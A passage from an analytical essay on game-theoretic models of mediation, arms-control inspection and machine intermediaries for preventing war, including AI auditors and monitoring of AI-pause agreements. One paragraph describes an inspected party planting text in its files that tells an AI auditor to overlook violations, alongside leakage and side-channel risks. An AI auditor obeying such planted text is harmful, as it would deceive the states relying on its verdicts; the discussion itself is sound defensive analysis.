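The mediator gives the strong side 0.7 five times in eight and 0.5 three times in eight, which averages 0.625, the same as under the arbitrator. Weak sides also receive the same average from both third parties, so the temptation to lie is the same, and so is the amount of war needed to offset it. The arbitrator can tell the strong side that its opponent is weak because the strong side can't act on the knowledge. The mediator can't prevent the strong side from acting on it, so it has to keep the strong side uncertain about its opponent's strength.

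This result would surprise anyone who thinks a machine needs weapons to prevent war, but it applies only to the information problem. The model ends when both sides accept a division. It leaves out power shifts and later violations of the agreement.

It also leaves out leaks. In 3/16 of all disputes, a strong side has accepted half from a weak opponent. If the strong side found this out a month later and could still attack, it would do better by fighting. A leak could therefore put more disputes at risk than the 1/8 in which the mediator walks away. An arbitrator with the power to enforce settlements would not have this problem, but a machine without that power would have to keep this information secret for as long as the settlement was supposed to last.

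### Inspection, compulsion and walking away

The 7/8 figure depends on the assumptions that joining is voluntary, that the third party hears reports of strength but cannot check them, and that it can commit to walking away. A machine might change any of these conditions.

If the machine could verify strength, nobody could bluff, so it would not have to let anyone fight, and the remaining 1/8 risk of war would disappear. Two strong sides would get half each, which both prefer to the 0.35 they would expect from fighting. If the machine published its findings, a strong side would insist on 0.7 against a weak one. Weak sides would then average 0.4, less than the 0.4375 they get from a mediator who cannot verify strength. A weak state might therefore oppose inspection even though it would remove the risk of war.

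The machine could avoid this by keeping its findings secret. It could then recommend half to three-quarters of unequal pairs, and strong sides would still accept. They would average 0.525 and weak sides 0.475, with no war. (Inspecting an army may reveal much more than its strength, which is a separate difficulty.)

Suppose instead that the machine cannot verify strength but bans war and imposes equal shares. These rules would work on any side that joined. But a strong side gets 0.5 by joining and 0.525 by staying out and fighting, so it stays out. An outside sponsor could cover the shortfall, which is only 0.025. The sponsor would have to pay both sides, for a total of 0.05 per dispute, because a payment reserved for the strong would tempt the weak to claim they were strong. Both sides would also have accepted equal shares before they knew how strong they would be, when war was worth only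 0.35 on average.

The ability to walk away is harder to judge. When two sides both report that they are strong, each would prefer an even split to a war worth 0.35, and a mediator who cares about peace will want to propose one. But if weak sides expect this, they will claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues find that mediators who can't commit to quitting do no better than direct talks. Arbitrators who can't commit to quitting do even worse, because there is no scheme that both sides would agree to join.

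Human mediators apparently understand the problem. Meirowitz and colleagues interviewed Gianluca Esposito, a Council of Europe official who had taken part in mediations connected with the Bosnian war, and he confirmed the importance of a credible threat to quit if the parties persist with excessive demands. Meirowitz and colleagues also find that a mediator who may sometimes fail to quit can still do as well if that risk is small, because mediators who are able to quit can do so more often.

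A machine could be better at this than a person, since its makers could publish its rules beforehand and make them hard to change. But the governments that own it would have to stand by if something like a coin toss led it to allow a war that both sides wanted to avoid. If either side expects someone to override its decision, the threat has little force.

### When the secret is the cost of war

A state can also hide its resolve. In the earlier example, both sides agreed on the odds, but B's cost of fighting was either 0.1 or 0.4, and A made a final demand. *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) concludes that a mediator does not help in this situation.

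If the mediator passed B's answer on to A, a high-cost B would have the same reason to lie as when A asked directly. If the mediator promised never to pass the answer on, B might tell the truth, but A would know no more than before and would make the same risky demand.

Fey and Ramsay prove this for a wide class of negotiations, in which either side can always choose war over a settlement and the uncertainty is about costs. If the parties can reach an outcome through a mediator, they can also reach it by talking directly. This holds whether the mediator is neutral or biased, and regardless of how many meetings take place or which are private.

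In the proof, the two sides replace the mediator. Each announces its cost and a random number between 0 and 1. They add the numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to choose among the outcomes that the mediator might have recommended. Neither side can bias the result, because it is random as long as one of the two numbers is. If either side departs from the plan, they fight. Every outcome was at least as good as war for both sides, so neither gains by departing.

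The contrast with Hörner and colleagues comes from whether the secret affects the other side's prospects in war. If my rival is weak, I am more likely to win, so hiding its weakness can persuade me to accept half. My prospects don't change if my rival finds war painful, so although knowing this would help me decide how much to demand, hiding it doesn't make me more willing to settle.

An arbitrator could still prevent war in the example, without knowing B's cost, by giving each side half. Either type of B would prefer this to war, and so would A, which gets 0.4 by fighting. But A would have to give up its right to make the final demand. That right is worth 0.65 to A on average, which is more than the largest share a low-cost B would concede, 0.6. A would therefore refuse the arbitrator unless refusing meant going to war at once.

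If the mediator in the example had independent knowledge of B's true cost and told A, A would ask for an amount that B would accept, and there would be no war. A machine might gain such knowledge about factories or troop movements. It is much less clear how it could measure a leader's willingness to accept casualties, which the leader may not know until the war has begun.

The historical evidence that Fey and Ramsay collect mostly fits their theory. They reanalysed data on 688 disputes that began between 1937 and 1984 and found that mediators who only carried information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended. They also cite the political scientist Burcu Savun, who estimated that mediation succeeded about 40% of the time when the mediator was well informed but only about 1% of the time when the mediator had no independent information. But Savun measured a mediator's information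 by its embassies, trade and alliances with the parties, and a country with such ties can also apply pressure. That pressure may explain as much of the gap as knowledge does.

Private meetings may also help when the parties are still finding out what they want. *Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) models a mediator who goes back and forth between the parties, helping each discover step by step how much a settlement is worth to it. This procedure always allows them to reach an efficient settlement, which a mediator who consults them only once cannot guarantee. The result is more hopeful, but this mediator is helping each party with uncertainty about its own valuation as well as its rival's.

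### How talks can encourage arming

So far the number of strong sides has been fixed. Meirowitz and colleagues let each side decide in secret whether to arm before negotiations begin. This considerably changes the assessment of peace talks, because the danger of war is part of what discourages states from arming.

This example keeps the same numbers and sets the cost of arming at 1/8. Without talks, armed sides demand 0.7 and unarmed sides accept 0.3 from them, so war occurs only when both sides are armed. Arming gains a side 0.2 against an unarmed opponent but only 0.05 against an armed one. If half of all sides are armed, the average gain is 0.125, exactly the cost of arming, and a quarter of disputes end in war.

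Suppose that direct talks now settle one in ten of the disputes between two armed sides. This makes arming safer, so more states arm, until an armed side is as likely to end up in a war as it was before, which in this example is half the time. That happens when 5/9 of sides are armed. Because more sides are armed and each of them faces the same risk as before, the total chance of war rises from 25% to about 28%. Meirowitz and colleagues prove that talks have this effect whenever they make a given dispute more likely to end peacefully, as long as arming is neither very cheap nor very expensive and war is not too destructive.

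Confidential mediation avoids the problem. The mediator never gives an armed side more on average than it could get by fighting, and all the benefit of peace goes to the unarmed, so arming becomes less attractive. In the example, the share of armed sides falls to 7/16 and the chance of war to 5/32, or about 16%. Meirowitz and colleagues show that a mediator who cares only about settling the dispute at hand does as well as one who also aims to discourage arming, provided neither can inspect the parties or pay them.

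They leave the effect of inspection for future research, but the example can be extended to it. If a machine openly verified strength, an armed side would insist on at least 0.7 against an unarmed one. Arming would then bring an extra 0.2 whatever the opponent did, which is more than it costs, so both sides would arm. There would be no war, but spending on weapons would leave the two sides together worse off than with no third party. If the machine verified strength and kept the findings secret, it could make arming less rewarding, and only a third of sides would arm.

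| Arrangement | Share of sides that arm | Chance of war | Value left for the two sides together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No talks | 50% | 25% | 0.80 |
| Direct talks that settle a tenth of disputes between armed sides | 56% | 28% | 0.78 |
| Confidential mediator who cannot inspect | 44% | 16% | 0.84 |
| Open inspection, with shares that follow strength | 100% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Secret inspection by a mediator | 33% | 0% | 0.92 |

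The exact figures depend on the example, in which weapons come in only two sizes and have no use outside the dispute. The fourth row is the most worrying, because a machine that prevents war by giving each side what its army could win makes armies a bargaining asset, and rivals will compete to build them up. To avoid this, the machine has to limit arms directly or hold down the reward for having them, either by keeping secrets or by binding the stronger side to accept less than it could take.

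### Disclosure with conditions attached

Inspection may also fail because proof of strength can help a rival, as Japan's war plan would have helped Russia in 1904. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example. Country 2 has either a strong or a weak army, and it has a weak point in one of two places. Country 1 would gain by striking the right place but lose more by striking the wrong one, so it won't guess. If Country 2 lets inspectors in to confirm that its army is strong, they will also find the weak point. A strong Country 2 may therefore refuse to prove its strength, and Country 1, thinking that Country 2's army is probably weak, makes a demand that leads to war.

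Even a strong state has a reason to keep its strength hidden, so being able to prove it is not enough to reveal the truth. In many other settings it would be enough, because those with good news would prove it and the silence of the rest would show that they had none.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy, each side hands its decisions to a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other side's device. The device reveals its side's secrets only if the other device will do the same and then carry out the agreed settlement. In the example, Country 2 would open its bases to Country 1 only if Country 1 had bound itself not to use what it learned for an attack. A side that departs from the scheme learns nothing, and the others punish it.

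With such devices, rivals can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each side at least what it could secure while the others were punishing it, including every such outcome that avoids waste. The devices can verify what they are told, so they avoid the truth-telling condition that forced Hörner and colleagues' mediator to let some wars happen. The rivals also don't need a mediator. But the theorem establishes only that good outcomes are possible. Rivals would still have to agree on which one to aim for, and bad outcomes may also be stable.

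Two programs that each base their decisions on what the other will do could check each other forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by having each program cooperate unconditionally with some small probability, in a coordinated way. A cheat can exploit this slightly. If the probability is 1%, it can gain at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game.

It is harder to show that a program controls what its owner does. The program's code may also reveal the secrets it is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each side's AI agent could place a copy of itself in a sealed computing environment, where the copies would inspect each other and send out only the agreed results. If a copy tried to send anything else, the system would delete the contents. They wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and ability to commit that their theory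 requires.

For states, the commitment would have to cover much more than software. Once Country 1's generals know where the weak point is, they can use that information regardless of what their country's program has committed to. The sealed environment helps by keeping the location from them, so that Country 1 learns only that the army is strong. But a program can check another program's code more easily than it can verify the number of tanks a country has, so both countries would also need to trust the hardware, the people who built it and the data that went in.

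## Theory and history: arms races, inspection and time to respond

A state that opens its bases to prove it is keeping an arms treaty may also show its rival how to attack them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off and regard it as the main obstacle to arms control. The more familiar explanation is that states fear secret cheating. That fear alone does not explain why they refuse arms control, because a government that means to comply could let its rival inspect anything, and then neither would have to trust the other. An agreement would also save both a great deal of money, since the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016.

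### What an arms deal requires

In the main model, state B might build new weapons, which would harm state A. A can act against B at any time, by going to war or by arming in response, or it can offer B a share of whatever they dispute. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to try to arm. In a deal, A gives B a larger share as long as A finds no sign that B is arming. A version in which both sides can arm gives similar results.

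The deal must leave B with no reason to cheat:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W_B − P) − k

The right-hand side is B's gain from trying to arm. An attempt costs k and succeeds within one period with probability λ. Success raises B's fighting payoff to W_B, compared with the P it gets if A catches and punishes it. As in Powell's condition, δ is the weight on the next period. On the left, S is the surplus the two sides save by avoiding conflict, which is the most A can offer as a reward. B loses the reward if the attempt succeeds, because new weapons soon become obvious, or if it fails and A detects it, which happens with probability τ.

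If spies and satellites make τ high enough, nothing more is needed. If B has to admit inspectors, there is a second condition:

1 + δW_A − k + δ[λW_B + (1 − λ)Q] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

Here W_A is what A could get by fighting with what it learned from inspection, and Q is what B gets if it expels the inspectors and then fails to arm. The left-hand side is the sum of A's and B's best alternatives to the deal, plus the 1 that the stake yields in the current period. The right-hand side is the value of the stake for all time. If the left-hand side is larger, no division will keep both sides in the deal.

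For example, suppose the stake yields 1 a year and each year counts for nine-tenths of the one before, so the stake is worth 10 in total. An attempt to arm reduces B's payoff by 0.1 and has a 20% chance of succeeding in any year. A war today would give A 6 and B 2, while a war after B had its new weapons would give A 1 and B 7. With these numbers, B will keep the deal if A has at least a 31% chance of catching an attempt each year. The second condition holds as long as inspection raises A's value from war to no more than 7.11.

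| How A watches B | Yearly chance of catching an attempt | Chance needed | A's value from war | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spies and satellites | 20% | 31% | 6 | No deal, because B would cheat |
| Inspectors who learn a little else | 50% | 43% | 7 | Deal |
| Inspectors who learn a lot else | 50% | 49% | 7.5 | No deal, because A would attack |
| Inspector that reveals only compliance | Near 100% | 31% | 6 | Deal |

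The chance needed rises in the middle rows because an A with better prospects in war has less to spare for rewarding B.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection revealed nothing of military use, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however strongly B was tempted to cheat. This is true even if B could arm quickly and A could respond only slowly. With perfect inspection, A would learn of any cheating at once and so would be no worse off than if it had never made the deal.

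### Three arms races

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but spying could not provide it. Iraq had concealed how far its nuclear programme had got before the war, and it hid most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. Thorough inspection would have provided the proof, but it endangered Saddam. Washington was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could hardly investigate one without learning about the other. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites where this was a risk. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions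 ended. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off there would have been no war. This is the weakest part of their account, because it treats the campaign against Saddam as mainly a means of disarming Iraq. A perfectly discreet inspector would have given Saddam one less reason to hide things, but might not have changed the American wish to be rid of him.

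Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count, and the Washington and London naval treaties had no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military work, and conscription let a country expand its army quickly. Inspection could have dealt with both problems. The Allies had supervised Germany's disarmament closely after 1919 and believed the supervision worked. But Britain did not want anyone, especially France, to see how far its stocks of war material had run down. France relied on Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany. A machine that reported only "compliant" would have kept Britain's secret, but it would also have left France depending on a promise that Britain was poorly equipped to keep.

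During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited what they could count from a distance. Coe and Vaynman compare a 1964 proposal to freeze nuclear forces, which failed because it needed inspectors, with the later SALT I agreement, which relied on satellites. Satellites could detect launchers but not the missiles inside them, so negotiators limited launchers.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 included inspections. The missiles it banned were small and mobile, and the United States first demanded access to any site at any time. Officials in Washington nicknamed this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have opened even a breakfast-cereal factory to inspection, after they realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same right. One Soviet plant made both a banned missile, the SS-20, and a permitted one, the SS-25, with identical first stages. The Americans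 designed an X-ray sensor for the factory gate that could tell the two apart by measuring the second stage inside its closed canister. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals opposed inspection largely to hide waste and incompetence, so the leaders had less to lose from it than they had thought.

These arms races account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries, after adjusting for inflation. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much states would have saved if they had found a way around the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman show that the trade-off blocked some agreements in each race and infer that it explains a substantial share of all failures to control arms, but they chose the cases for their variety, not as a representative sample.

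A broader survey of 24 military technologies, *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), supports this. It examined how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply each technology is embedded in the rest of the economy and armed forces. Military and civilian nuclear programmes are hard to tell apart but fairly isolated, so states could admit inspectors without exposing much else. Almost no agreements have emerged for technologies that are widespread and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, such as cyber weapons. Vaynman and Volpe call this a "dead zone" and expect AI to fall there too, because an inspector would need to see inside the systems themselves. They suggest regulating what states do with AI instead, although a state could then respond only after the harm had occurred.

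### An inspector that reports one word

Suppose a machine could examine everything in B and report to A only whether B was complying. In the example, τ would rise to nearly 1, but human inspectors with enough access could achieve that too. The machine's advantage over them is that W_A would stay at 6, because A would learn nothing that helped it fight. The second condition would then hold easily, with a left-hand side of 9 against a total of 10.

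Coe and Vaynman consider a third-party monitor of this kind and see two ways it could fail. A may suspect the monitor of concealing a breach, or B may suspect A of having infiltrated it, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq. The average amount leaked would understate the second danger. If A has a one-in-ten chance of stealing all the machine's information, A's expected value from war rises only slightly, but A can wait to learn whether the theft has worked before deciding, and may attack if it has.

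Researchers have begun to build AI intermediaries for private data, though not for arms treaties. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues proposed in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) that a capable model could act as a trusted third party if its designers restricted its inputs and outputs and gave it no memory between uses. Cryptography can already compare two secret numbers, but it isn't practical for questions that require reading and judgement.

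In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) built a prototype AI auditor that examines private files and answers questions about them with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The auditor runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that outside software cannot read and that can prove which program it is running. Rowstron tested the auditor on the code behind 21 computer science papers, with questions such as whether the code implemented the system described, and it could tell the right code from code that belonged to something else. Each answer carries at most two bits, so 40 questions can reveal no more than about 80 bits.

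That is too little to copy a program or steal a long encryption key, but some military secrets are very short. The answers to about thirty well-chosen true-or-false questions would locate a missile launcher to within a hundred metres anywhere in the United States. A treaty would therefore have to fix the questions in advance instead of letting the rival choose them.

The inspected party can also attack the auditor by planting text in its own files that instructs the model to overlook violations. Rowstron's system can't block such text without reading less of the evidence, so it relies on a tamper-evident log of everything the auditor has read. Only the inspected party can decrypt the full log. The log might deter a company, because a court could order the company to decrypt it, but no court has that power over a nuclear state.

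A model on a sealed computer can still give secrets away in its answers. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) trained a model to resist such leaks and added a filter that rewrites suspicious answers, which reduced leakage to a negligible level. A fixed verdict needs less of this protection because there is little to rewrite. But their design does not address side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from physical signs such as timing or power use, and it requires everyone to trust the chip's maker. Their examples are Intel and Nvidia, American companies that China would be unlikely to accept as guarantors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that proof that the right program is running cannot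 establish that an AI agent's intentions are legitimate.

Inspectors of nuclear warheads face the same problem with far simpler equipment. They must confirm that an object due for dismantling is a real warhead without learning how it works. One method passes neutrons through the object to identify its materials, but earlier versions recorded a full spectrum, which could reveal the design. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof of concept that uses separate analogue components to count neutrons only in a few chosen energy windows. The inspector never collects the rest of the spectrum, so it cannot leak. Rivals could also examine a circuit like this piece by piece, which would be much harder with a large AI model.

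Even simple measurements can reveal more than their designers intend, and *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) studies the mathematics of recovering an object from very limited X-ray data. For treaties on weapons that a sensor can recognise, a narrow device may be a better inspector than a general AI. The case for AI is strongest where the inspector has to interpret what it finds, for example to understand the purpose of a program.

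### Verdicts without evidence

Even if the machine leaked nothing, A would have to act on a verdict it could not check. Coe and Vaynman's main model assumes that monitoring produces no false alarms. They say that a low rate would make little difference, but that deals become harder to sustain as the rate grows. Even a low rate matters when verdicts are frequent, because a machine that issued one each month and wrongly accused a compliant state 1% of the time would have about a 70% chance of doing so at least once in ten years.

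Publishing the evidence would help other governments judge an accusation, but it might also expose B's secrets and show future cheats how the machine detected the breach. The treaty could have the machine release evidence only after finding a breach, similar to DiGiovanni and Clifton's conditional disclosure. But a false alarm would then expose the secrets of a state that had done nothing wrong.

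The verdict itself gives A information about B. Under a ban, a verdict of "compliant" reveals that B does not have the weapon, which B may prefer to leave in doubt. One disputed theory about Iraq is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he might still have banned weapons, in which case even a one-word report would have revealed too much. Coe and Vaynman reject the theory, citing work by Gregory Koblentz that found no evidence for it. A verdict of "in breach" reveals that B is building something and may not have finished, which is when an attack is most tempting. A separate verdict for each site would also give A a target. A single verdict for the whole country would reveal less, but A would not know what to demand that B shut down.

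According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), some ways of verifying an AI model could also advance a rival's capabilities by uncovering properties that nobody knew the model had. A sealed inspector would have to keep such discoveries from both sides.

### Detection in time to respond

After a machine detects a breach, someone still has to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause on frontier AI agreed between a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances by doing its own research and copying the leader's methods. If only the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to copy as the gap closes.

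During a mutual pause the gap stays the same, but both countries keep accumulating chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. The later the trailing country starts cheating, the faster it catches up. It would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated from the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after one year and 5.7 months if it started after two.

In the game that Gan builds on this, keeping the pause is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring. Secretly advancing is worth 3.2 if the rival doesn't respond in time, an open race is worth 1.0, and staying paused while the rival advances is worth 0.6. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up in the race. Cheating therefore has no expected advantage once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

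If monitoring detects cheating at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of detection within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), so a shorter window needs a higher m to give the same chance. But monitoring costs each country 27 per unit of m, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing, so m cannot exceed about 0.056. At that rate, the chance of detection reaches 32% after 6.89 months, which is the critical response window. The follower's catch-up time falls below this window at month 18.9. After that, neither country would pay for enough monitoring to deter the follower.

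| Case | Last month in which the pause is supportable |
|---|---|
| Base example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| The leader's chance to break out also speeds up as computing power grows | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never supportable |

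Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to keep. The model stops applying at 31.8 months, when so little of the planned 36-month pause remains that the pause would end before a cheater could catch up.

The dates and the critical window follow from assumed inputs, so none of the dates is a forecast. Gan chose the national payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The growth rate of computing power and the leader's fixed 12-month window in the base example are also assumptions. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If computing power doubled every three months, the base date would fall from 18.9 to 10.9. Being overtaken during the pause is decisive in the game, although in the simulation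 the leader still reaches the most advanced level of AI first after restarting on schedule.

This level of monitoring may also be too low to reassure a government. A 32% chance of discovery makes cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheated would still go undetected about two times in three. Reducing that risk to 10% would require six times as much monitoring, which would cost each country more than three times what it gains from the pause.

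Faster detection helps only if the response is also fast. If the leader takes ℓ months to restart and the follower needs T months to catch up, the cheating must be detected within T − ℓ months of its start. The chance of that is 1 − e^(−m(T − ℓ)). When ℓ is as long as T, the window is zero and no amount of monitoring helps. Two years into the pause, T is 5.7 months, so a leader that took six months to restart would be overtaken even if it detected the cheating on the first day.

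This seems to contradict Coe and Vaynman's result that perfect inspection works even when A responds slowly. Their argument depends on A being no worse off after the cheating than it would have been without a deal. But a leader that has paused its research may be worse off, because without the deal it would have kept advancing. The result is more likely to hold for treaties that don't weaken either side's ability to respond.

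The injured country must also be willing to carry out the response. In Gan's game, the only punishment is to resume the race. When Gan replaces the assumed risks with those from the simulation, a race from the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, and the leader would rather be overtaken than join it. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and the pause is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. With a much lower risk of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start, but countries gain so little from avoiding a race that the pause is supportable for only 0.1 months at the base monitoring cost.

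A machine enforcer could in principle act faster and with a penalty less dangerous to the side imposing it. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance with nuclear commitments but mainly leaves enforcement to states, by reporting to the UN Security Council. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) contrasts this with tamper-proof chips that would not run a prohibited computation, so the same device would verify and enforce compliance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding such a device to AI chips as a trusted third party between states, inside an enclosure that even a determined government could not open. If the device worked, ℓ would be close to zero for every chip that carried it. It would do nothing about chips made in secret without it, and a false alarm could shut down a compliant country's data centres before anyone reviewed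 the evidence.

Gan counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the secrets it may expose. In the base example, the necessary monitoring rises by about 70% between the start of the pause and month 18. If more monitoring also exposes more secrets, the transparency–security trade-off gets worse as the pause goes on, and a confidential inspector becomes more valuable.

### Political openings

Whether governments try any of this depends partly on their politics. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman 2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only slightly more than the number of wars between states. The book argues that agreements become more likely when upheaval inside a country, such as a change of leader or public unrest, makes its rivals less sure what it wants. States that had relied on informal understandings then hedge by writing them down, with light monitoring, while states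 that had expected to be cheated see some chance of success and risk an agreement, but only with intrusive inspection.

As an example of the second path, suppose a government gains 1 from an agreement if its rival is honest. If the rival cheats, the government loses 3 without inspection and 0.5 with it. A government that thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is honest expects to lose 0.35 even with inspection, so it stays out. If a new leader takes power in the rival country and the estimate rises to 50%, the government expects to gain 0.25 from an inspected agreement but would still expect to lose 1 from an uninspected one.

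The INF Treaty fits this account. In September 1987 Ronald Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Soviet advisers had been studying Reagan's troubles after the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the 1986 elections. The two governments signed the treaty in December. But political change can also destroy agreements. The interwar naval treaties collapsed after politics shifted in Germany and Japan.

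New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. No nuclear arms control agreement is now in force anywhere, according to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification*, and the number of nuclear weapons is rising again after decades of cuts. If Vaynman is right, a change of government could make a deal possible again before the two sides trust each other. They would then need an inspection method that was ready to use. In late 1983, just after the first INF talks had broken down, the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratory for ways to monitor missile factories. Sandia had built a full-scale test site before the INF Treaty was signed four years later.

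## Theory: stakes that cannot be divided and rules that rivals cannot agree on

Some stakes cannot be split, such as a throne or a shrine that two faiths each insist on controlling alone. Fearon doubted that such stakes often cause war, and Powell treats the underlying problem as one of commitment. If Powell is right, a machine enforcer could deal with these disputes too.

### A coin toss for the whole prize

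War over an indivisible stake works like a lottery in which both sides also bear the losses of fighting. In the base case, it is worth 0.4 to each side. A coin toss for the whole prize gives each side the same even chance of winning without those losses, so it is worth 0.5. Both sides prefer any lottery that gives A between a 40% and a 60% chance of winning to war, so there is still a bargaining range, made up of odds rather than shares of the prize. Powell extends this argument to states that enjoy risk. Such a state might prefer war to a guaranteed half of the prize, but the coin toss offers it the same gamble without the fighting.

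An even split would need no enforcement here, because neither side could gain by attacking. But the loser of the toss has nothing and could still fight for 0.4, so it will accept the result only if it expects a penalty above 0.4 for attacking. Powell compares this to a contract dispute in which both companies would save money by going to arbitration, but only if the loser cannot take the case to court afterwards.

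An enforcer that could impose the penalty would therefore remove the problem, but it would need the most force against the stronger side. Suppose A would win a war four times in five, and the lottery gives A the same odds. If B loses the draw, fighting is worth only 0.1 to B, so a small penalty restrains it. If A loses, as it would one time in five, fighting is still worth 0.7 to A, so the enforcer would need a much larger penalty to stop A from trying to take the prize by force.

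Powell assumes full information, so the argument does not solve the information problem. If both sides are too confident of winning, no lottery can satisfy them both, just as no split could.

### Stakes that people refuse to gamble with

The coin toss also works only if people care about who gets the prize and not about how. Suppose each side regards gambling with its holy city as a betrayal, and that this lowers the value of the toss to it by 0.15. The toss is then worth 0.35, which is less than war, so neither side will take part and the enforcer will have no result to enforce. The same happens with any reduction above 0.1, because that is all each side would lose by fighting instead.

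Some people do seem to treat certain stakes as indivisible. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) presented hypothetical peace deals to 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. They first identified participants with a sacred value, defined as rejecting any trade-off over an issue, however much their own people stood to gain. By this measure, 46% of the settlers held a sacred value against giving up any part of the Land of Israel, and 54% of the students held sacred values about both Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return.

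A random third of each group saw a painful compromise, such as an Israeli withdrawal from 99% of the West Bank. Another third saw the same compromise with an added material benefit, such as a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. The benefit made people without sacred values less hostile to the deal, as the bargaining model predicts, but it made those with sacred values angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal.

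In two of the six experiments, the added benefit was a life of peace and prosperity, free from the other side's violence, rather than money. A machine enforcer would have to offer roughly the same thing, and in the experiments this offer also provoked more opposition from people with sacred values.

The remaining third saw the original compromise together with a symbolic concession by the other side, such as Israel apologising for the wrongs done to the Palestinians, or the Palestinians giving up their claim to a right of return. Among students with sacred values, this roughly halved the odds of intense anger. Among settlers, it cut the odds of strong support for violence by three-quarters. The concessions did not make people any more confident that the deal would work, so they must have helped in some way other than by providing reassurance, which is what an enforcer supplies.

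Ginges and colleagues conducted a survey and did not offer anyone a lottery. Defenders of the lottery could also reply that war puts the holy city at risk too, so anyone willing to fight for it has already accepted a worse gamble. This is a good reply to someone who wants the best chance of keeping the city, but a weaker one to someone who would accept losing it in battle and would not sign it away. A more practical reply is that symbolic concessions may reduce the amount that taking part subtracts from the value of the toss. If an apology lowered that amount from 0.15 to 0.05, the toss would be worth 0.45 and would again be better than war.

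Sacred values could also weaken the penalty. Atran argues in *What Sustains Wars* that programmes which rely mainly on material rewards or punishments to win over devoted fighters could backfire. If threats harden the loser's resolve, a penalty of 0.4 may not be enough, and a larger one might not be either.

### Holy places and public claims

In a summary on the page *holy places*, the political scientist Ron Hassner calls dividing shared shrines impossible and optimism about sharing them dangerous, with exceptions only at small folk sites where "it matters the least". Dumper, in *Managing Contested Holy Sites*, adopts Hassner's term "non-fungible" for places that, unlike farmland or mineral deposits, nobody can exchange or pay compensation for.

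None of this rules out a coin toss, which requires neither dividing nor exchanging the stake. A toss over a holy place fails if believers refuse to stake it, or if the losing side goes on wanting it for centuries. In the second case, the enforcer would have to keep up its threat for as long.

Sacred territory may be easier to divide than a shrine. Sosis argues in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* that people think of a holy land as an idea with vague borders, so they can give up ground while keeping the idea whole. Israeli governments had declared Gaza eternally united with Israel since 1972, but they handed over its government in 1993 and removed the settlers in 2005. During the first Gulf War, Saudi Arabia let Jewish American soldiers onto land that its laws closed to Jews, and the soldiers wore identity tags marked "Protestant B". If rivals can divide the land, they don't need a lottery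 to decide who gets it.

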